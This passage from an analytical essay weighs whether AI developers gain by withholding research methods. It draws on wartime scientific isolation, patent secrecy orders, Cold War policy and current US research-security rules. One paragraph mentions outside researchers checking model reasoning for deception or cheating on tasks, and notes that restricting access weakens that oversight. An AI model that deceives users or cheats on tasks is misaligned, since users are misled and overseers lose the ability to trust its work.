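Mathematics may show what happens when testing ideas takes hardly any equipment. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under certain conditions. About ten thousand agents had produced it in 88 hours, and mathematicians were still reviewing it. The day before, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs for two related sets of equations, after working for about a year with Claude and Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after word of their progress had reached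 the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into Codex. Secrecy would be weak protection whether the two groups came close to the same result independently or a rumour was enough to prompt one of them to start.

AI methods usually need experiments, so a shortage of chips could keep both changes from having much effect. A follower still waiting for a data centre gains nothing from getting the method sooner. Anthropic lists the supply of chips and electricity among the things that could slow even the leaders.

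But secrecy stops mattering here only if the search doesn't use the same scarce chips as the final training run. If it does, withholding a method could set the follower back further, because agents could propose more ideas than the follower has the compute to test. Gusev and Bernal Neira set agents to work on problems in optimisation and physical science without giving them any ideas, and within weeks had more results than they could review in months. Suppose agents propose 200 plausible training methods, and a proper test of each uses 1% of the compute for a final run. Testing them all would use as much compute as two final runs. A paper that identifies the one that works would save the follower nearly all of that compute.

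Researchers have measured roughly how often certain agents reproduce academic papers, most of which describe experiments far smaller than the training of a frontier model. No agent in these tests had both a large cluster and a leading company's unpublished recipe, so applying the results to any of these outcomes, or to competition between companies or countries, requires inference. So far, agents seem better at engineering than at judging which research to pursue. If that lasts, withholding methods will probably matter more than before against followers with plenty of chips, though this would change if the agents' judgement caught up.

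### When the leader keeps its best agents

In the comparison so far, both sides have had equally good agents. In practice, a leader can use its newest model internally before anyone else has it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. OpenAI also used an unreleased model for its mathematics. Epoch AI adds that leading companies can run more copies of the best models than their rivals, and that this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

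This advantage doesn't depend on any secret method. Suppose each new generation of model takes both sides nine months, three for engineering and six for computing. If the leader's private agents cut the engineering to one month, the leader needs seven months per generation while the follower still needs nine. After four generations the leader is eight months further ahead, even if it publishes every method immediately. If the follower then gets equally good agents, the gap stops growing but doesn't shrink.

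Because the six months of computing would remain, even agents that did the engineering instantly would gain the leader no more than three months per generation. Followers also have agents. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, so a follower's agents may be nearly as useful as the leader's for ordinary engineering. The leader gains more if its newest model can do something that older ones can't do at all, such as recognise when a research direction is worth pursuing.

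To get this engineering help, a follower has to build an equally good model, buy access to the leader's or steal its weights. Published papers can't supply it. If the leader's advantage comes mainly from its AI agents, guarding the weights and choosing when to sell access will matter more than restricting what its researchers publish.

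## What cutting off research does to both sides

A leader that withholds its methods may also slow itself down, because it can lose ideas, criticism and recruits that openness would have brought. Its lead grows by the follower's delay minus its own, so a restriction that delays the follower by four months and the leader by one adds three months to the lead.

A follower that gets every method late usually stays a fixed number of months behind, but a leader that finds fewer improvements loses more time every year. Suppose the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year and its methods become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. If secrecy cuts the gain from methods to 2.7 times, effective compute grows only 10.8-fold, which sets the leader back about half a month a year. After four years, that loss would cancel out the benefit of delaying the follower by two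 months, if the follower's own research carried on as before.

Nobody has measured this loss at an AI company, but economists have measured it in older cases where a war or a change in the law altered what scientists and inventors could read.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

In 1914 World War I divided most of the world's scientists into an Allied camp and a Central Powers camp led by Germany. Journals from the other side arrived very late, and scientists cancelled international conferences or held them within one camp. After the war the Allies boycotted German and Austrian scientists. Both sides lost a lot, because each had produced much of the leading prewar research. Germans had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, the British 20% and the French 15%.

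Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to measure how much scientists depend on recent foreign work. They combined lists of the world's university professors with the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to new research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Scientists probably cited less of this research because they had not seen it, rather than out of patriotism, since citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way.

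The study then compared scientists in the same country who had relied on different sources. American biochemists had relied on the best research from the enemy camp, and American biologists on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' paper output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the enemy's best research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and when they allowed for separate trends in each camp and field.

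Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Above-median scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as below-median ones. Part of that difference arises because scientists who publish little have few papers to lose, but it still suggests that a leader's secrecy hurts capable followers most.

An AI company that stops publishing can still read everyone else's papers, so its researchers don't lose what the biochemists lost unless other developers also stop publishing. The study is therefore better evidence of what a follower loses, or of what everyone loses if every developer stops. It probably overstates the follower's loss, because the biochemists lost nearly all new work from half the scientific world and couldn't study a rival's product over the internet or train a model on its answers. The finding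 about the top 1% applies better to AI, because companies withhold the methods they think most valuable and could deprive a follower of most of what it wanted while still publishing hundreds of minor papers.

### Patents under secrecy orders

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an application secret if disclosure might harm the country's defence. By mid-1945 the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, on roughly one in 25 applications, including some for radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. From 1941 an inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders together on 30 November 1945, and most of those it kept concerned nuclear energy.

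Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, tested whether the secrecy orders worked by tracking 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. He searched for them in the text of other patents and in Google's scanned books. Before 1945, writers used words from secret patents no more than words from ordinary ones. After the orders ended, use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed high. The orders seem to have kept the technology out of print, but foreign governments may still have learned of it. Gross also left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies are known to have succeeded.

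Measuring how much secrecy held back later invention was harder, because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret. Patents under secrecy orders eventually drew more than one and a half times as many citations as similar patents. Gross therefore compared secret patents from early in the war, which stayed hidden for years, with secret patents from 1945, which stayed hidden for months, using ordinary patents of the same type and year as a baseline. Among inventors without government research contracts, the secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to draw later citations than those from 1940. The difference showed up in inventions that followed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy had reduced follow-on work for a few years, but inventors hadn't abandoned the ideas for good.

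Patents from the government's research contractors showed no such loss, possibly because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers.

Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent there, even up to 1960. This was mostly true of small firms and those without research contracts. They may have stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents, though Gross thinks the pattern among small firms suggests they did less research. The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about a tenth of the terms from other patents. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

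An AI company that keeps its method secret avoids these commercial losses, because it can still use the method and sell the resulting model at once. The losses are more relevant when a government forbids a company to export what it has made. Both secrecy and export bans reduce follow-on invention, and much of that loss falls on other people in the leader's own country. If American companies hide their methods to slow Chinese developers, they also slow American start-ups, universities and each other.

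Gross found that secrecy orders affected large firms less, and he suggests that some could even benefit, because secrecy also holds back competitors who would have built on their work. A company's interest in withholding a method can therefore differ from its country's, even when both cite a foreign rival as the reason.

### Publishing patents sooner

A 1999 law had the opposite effect to a secrecy order, bringing forward the publication of American patents by about a year and a half. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) compared the affected patents with unaffected European "twins". The American patents began to receive more follow-on citations, and received them sooner. Patents in distant but related areas overlapped more, very similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Inventors were probably borrowing more from other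 fields and duplicating less work in their own. In an earlier version of the paper, Hegde and colleagues estimated that firms one standard deviation more exposed to the change raised their research spending by 4%.

A patent holder can still sue anyone who copies a published invention, so it loses less by publishing early than an AI company with no such protection would. Eighteen months is also a long time in AI, more than twice the average gap between American and Chinese models. DeepMind's six-month embargo is a third as long and should do less harm to follow-on research. The benefit of reducing duplication could be larger in AI, though. Developers must be using some of their research compute to repeat experiments that another company has already run.

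### Security by accomplishment

The American government faced the same choice over university research during the Cold War. Around 1980 officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons. The attempts to review cryptography papers came from the same period. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University.

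The 1982 Corson report accepted that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but found that universities and open publication had contributed little. It rejected "security through secrecy" and suggested that "security by accomplishment may have more to offer as a general national strategy" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012). On this view, a country stays ahead by doing better research, which it does when its scientists can read and criticise each other's work.

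This argument depends partly on what the follower lacks. Soviet chipmakers were short of pure materials and production skill, which they could not get from university papers. A follower with good factories and engineers might have gained much more from the same papers. The panel also had to assume that Americans would make better use of American research than anyone else did. That is plausible for a country with more laboratories, money and customers for new technology, but the argument holds only in fields where it is true. Google published the transformer, but OpenAI made better use of it for several years.

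President Reagan adopted much of the panel's view in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, keeps the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the research, and it must decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. This rule was meant to stop officials from approving a project as open and then objecting to the results, as the NSA had tried to do in cryptography.

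The directive makes a potentially large exception for restrictions under existing law, since officials had used export law against conference papers. Critics noticed at the time that the government had kept some room for control, and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* describes a loophole found in a careful reading of the directive and its covering memorandum.

NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so the directive has never required an AI company to publish anything. But it protects a university group that finds its own version of a company's secret method and wants to publish it.

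### American research rules in 2026

The directive has lasted four decades. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defence, told his department that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Early in 2026, Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* still described the directive as current. American export rules follow the same principle by exempting technology that comes from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it.

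American scientists now face tighter limits on whom they may work with. Congress has barred the Pentagon from paying universities to do fundamental research with foreign institutions on a list. By August 2026 the list had 130 entries, most of them Chinese, and a July expansion had added prominent civilian universities, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). On 17 August the Pentagon told universities to audit their foreign collaborations by the end of the month. The audits led to more than 80 terminations or related actions at 30 universities, according to a Pentagon statement carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*.

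The NSF announced a similar ban in July, covering organisations on several government lists. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) expected it to take effect in the fiscal year that began on 1 October. NSDD-189 rules out restrictions on conducting or publishing unclassified research unless a statute provides for them. The Pentagon's ban is based on an act of Congress, but the NSF presented its own as agency policy, which seems harder to reconcile with the directive.

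The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) accepts that protecting sensitive research should not unduly slow innovation. It also calls for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) cites academics who feared that a further proposed rule could bring the United States and China close to "near-complete decoupling".

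Under these rules, an American professor can still publish a paper that a researcher in Beijing can read. The rules mainly cut off joint work, through which people pass on know-how. If a competitor lacks know-how, cutting off joint work makes more sense than restricting papers. But most of the know-how about training very large AI models is in companies, because universities can't afford the chips. The rules are therefore unlikely to deprive DeepSeek or Moonshot of much, and American universities may lose some good collaborators.

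### What an AI company loses by closing

A company that publishes a method gets free improvements to it from other people. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published R1, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University posted several changes to DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning procedure. A model trained with these changes scored slightly higher on competition mathematics than a comparable DeepSeek model, after half as many training steps. The same month, researchers in Singapore found that a bias in the procedure made wrong answers grow longer during training, and showed how to remove it. A company that kept a similar procedure secret would have had to notice the bias itself.

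These corrections sped up DeepSeek's work but gave it no advantage over competitors, who could use them too. A leader that cares only about its lead might reasonably give up such help. A follower has more reason to want the help because it has fewer chips to use for finding its own mistakes.

Secrecy can also make hiring harder. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and a former DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a career killer. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to young biologists and found that employers who let their scientists publish tended to offer lower pay. A company that forbids publication should therefore expect to pay more. The leading AI companies can afford it. Paying 1,000 researchers an extra $200,000 a year each would cost $200 million, or 4% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research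 compute in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer access to more chips than any university has, and they have kept recruiting well since they stopped publishing most of their methods. Secrecy is probably a more serious hiring problem for a company that has neither the chips nor the money.

The loss of outside scrutiny is harder to make up for. In 2025 a group at the University of Washington trained one of Alibaba's open-weight mathematics models with random rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards did not work on Meta's Llama models. Much of the apparent benefit of the training must have come from abilities that Alibaba's model already had, so other researchers had been drawing the wrong lesson from their experiments on it. Only researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic could run this experiment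 on their own companies' best models, and they may be less inclined to doubt a method that seems to be working.

Safety research suffers in the same way, though companies can limit the damage by publishing their safety findings, as Anthropic does. But some material is useful to both safety researchers and competitors. Outside researchers read a model's reasoning to check whether the model is deceiving users or cheating on a task, so Anthropic probably made this checking harder when it restricted access to that reasoning to stop others from distilling its models. A company can give chosen evaluators private access, but they then need its permission to see the evidence, and perhaps to publish what they find.

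### Ideas that came from China

Western developers have adopted several methods that Chinese laboratories published. Mistral's first reasoning models used DeepSeek's procedure and one of the changes from ByteDance and Tsinghua. In December 2025 Mistral released a large model whose architecture closely resembled that of DeepSeek's V3. The Information reported in January 2025 that Meta had set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had cut its costs.

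Some of these ideas have moved between the United States and China more than once. Keller Jordan and others in the United States developed Muon, a more efficient procedure for adjusting a model's weights, during the public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly. Moonshot had to stabilise Muon before it could train Kimi K2. If an American company had kept Muon secret, it might have had to discover both the instability and the fix on its own.

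We know most about developers that publish, such as Mistral. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't disclose which outside methods they use, but their researchers can read the same papers and are unlikely to ignore them. Suppose ideas from Chinese papers make a leader's training 1.2 times as efficient each year. If its effective compute grows twelvefold a year with those ideas, it would grow tenfold without them, and the leader would lose almost a month of progress a year. That loss is modest, but any delay that secrecy imposes on a follower may be modest too.

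The leader suffers this loss only if the follower stops sharing its own work. American companies stopped publishing many of their methods in 2023, and Chinese companies published more over the next two years, so one side's secrecy doesn't automatically provoke the other's. Chinese developers shared their work because they wanted customers and a reputation, and they may also stop for their own reasons. Alibaba kept the weights of its Qwen3-Max model private in 2025, which a company with a product to sell might do regardless of what its American competitors did.

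A government can retaliate more deliberately, and China's draft export controls would give it a way to do so. Stopping Chinese developers from publishing would hurt China's own companies first, because the developers learn from each other's papers and would each have to repeat more of the others' experiments with scarce chips. This may be one reason the draft exempts open-source releases. But governments sometimes accept a loss at home to impose one abroad, and officials could drop the exemption later.

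### If the leader employs most of the talent

People who favour secrecy can reply that a leader that already employs much of the field's talent loses little by withholding its methods, because most of the people who would have improved them can still read them at work. Suppose a field produces 100 useful ideas a year, each group produces ideas in proportion to its number of researchers, and no two groups find the same one. The leader employs 60% of the researchers and each of four followers employs 10%.

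| Who publishes | Ideas available to the leader | Ideas available to each follower |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 |
| Only the followers | 100 | 40 |
| Nobody | 60 | 10 |

The leader does best when it stops publishing and the others continue, not counting the follow-on ideas that outsiders would have found in its work. Even if everyone stops publishing, the leader has six times as many ideas as any follower, though it advances more slowly than before. If all five groups were the same size and none published, each would have only 20 ideas and none would have a lead. In practice, different groups often find the same idea, which makes every loss in the table smaller.

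Gross's results support this reply, since large firms and government contractors suffered least from secrecy orders. But the reply applies better to the United States as a whole than to any single American company. The country employs a large share of the best AI researchers, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI keep their methods from each other as well as from China, so each has only its own ideas and whatever it learns from gossip and new recruits.

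The reply also depends on a company's own staff being able to read its secrets. A company that fears spies and departing employees has to restrict who knows what, so it loses some of the benefit of employing so many people. This may be why GCHQ, despite its many mathematicians, was slow to find a practical method of public-key encryption.

A country can have a large share of the world's research talent and still miss much of the variety in research. After the First World War separated scientists into two camps in 1914, the titles of the camps' papers became less alike, which suggests that they began to work on different things. Chinese developers have concentrated on saving compute because they are short of it. An American laboratory with plenty of chips might take longer to look for the same savings, even if it had many good researchers.
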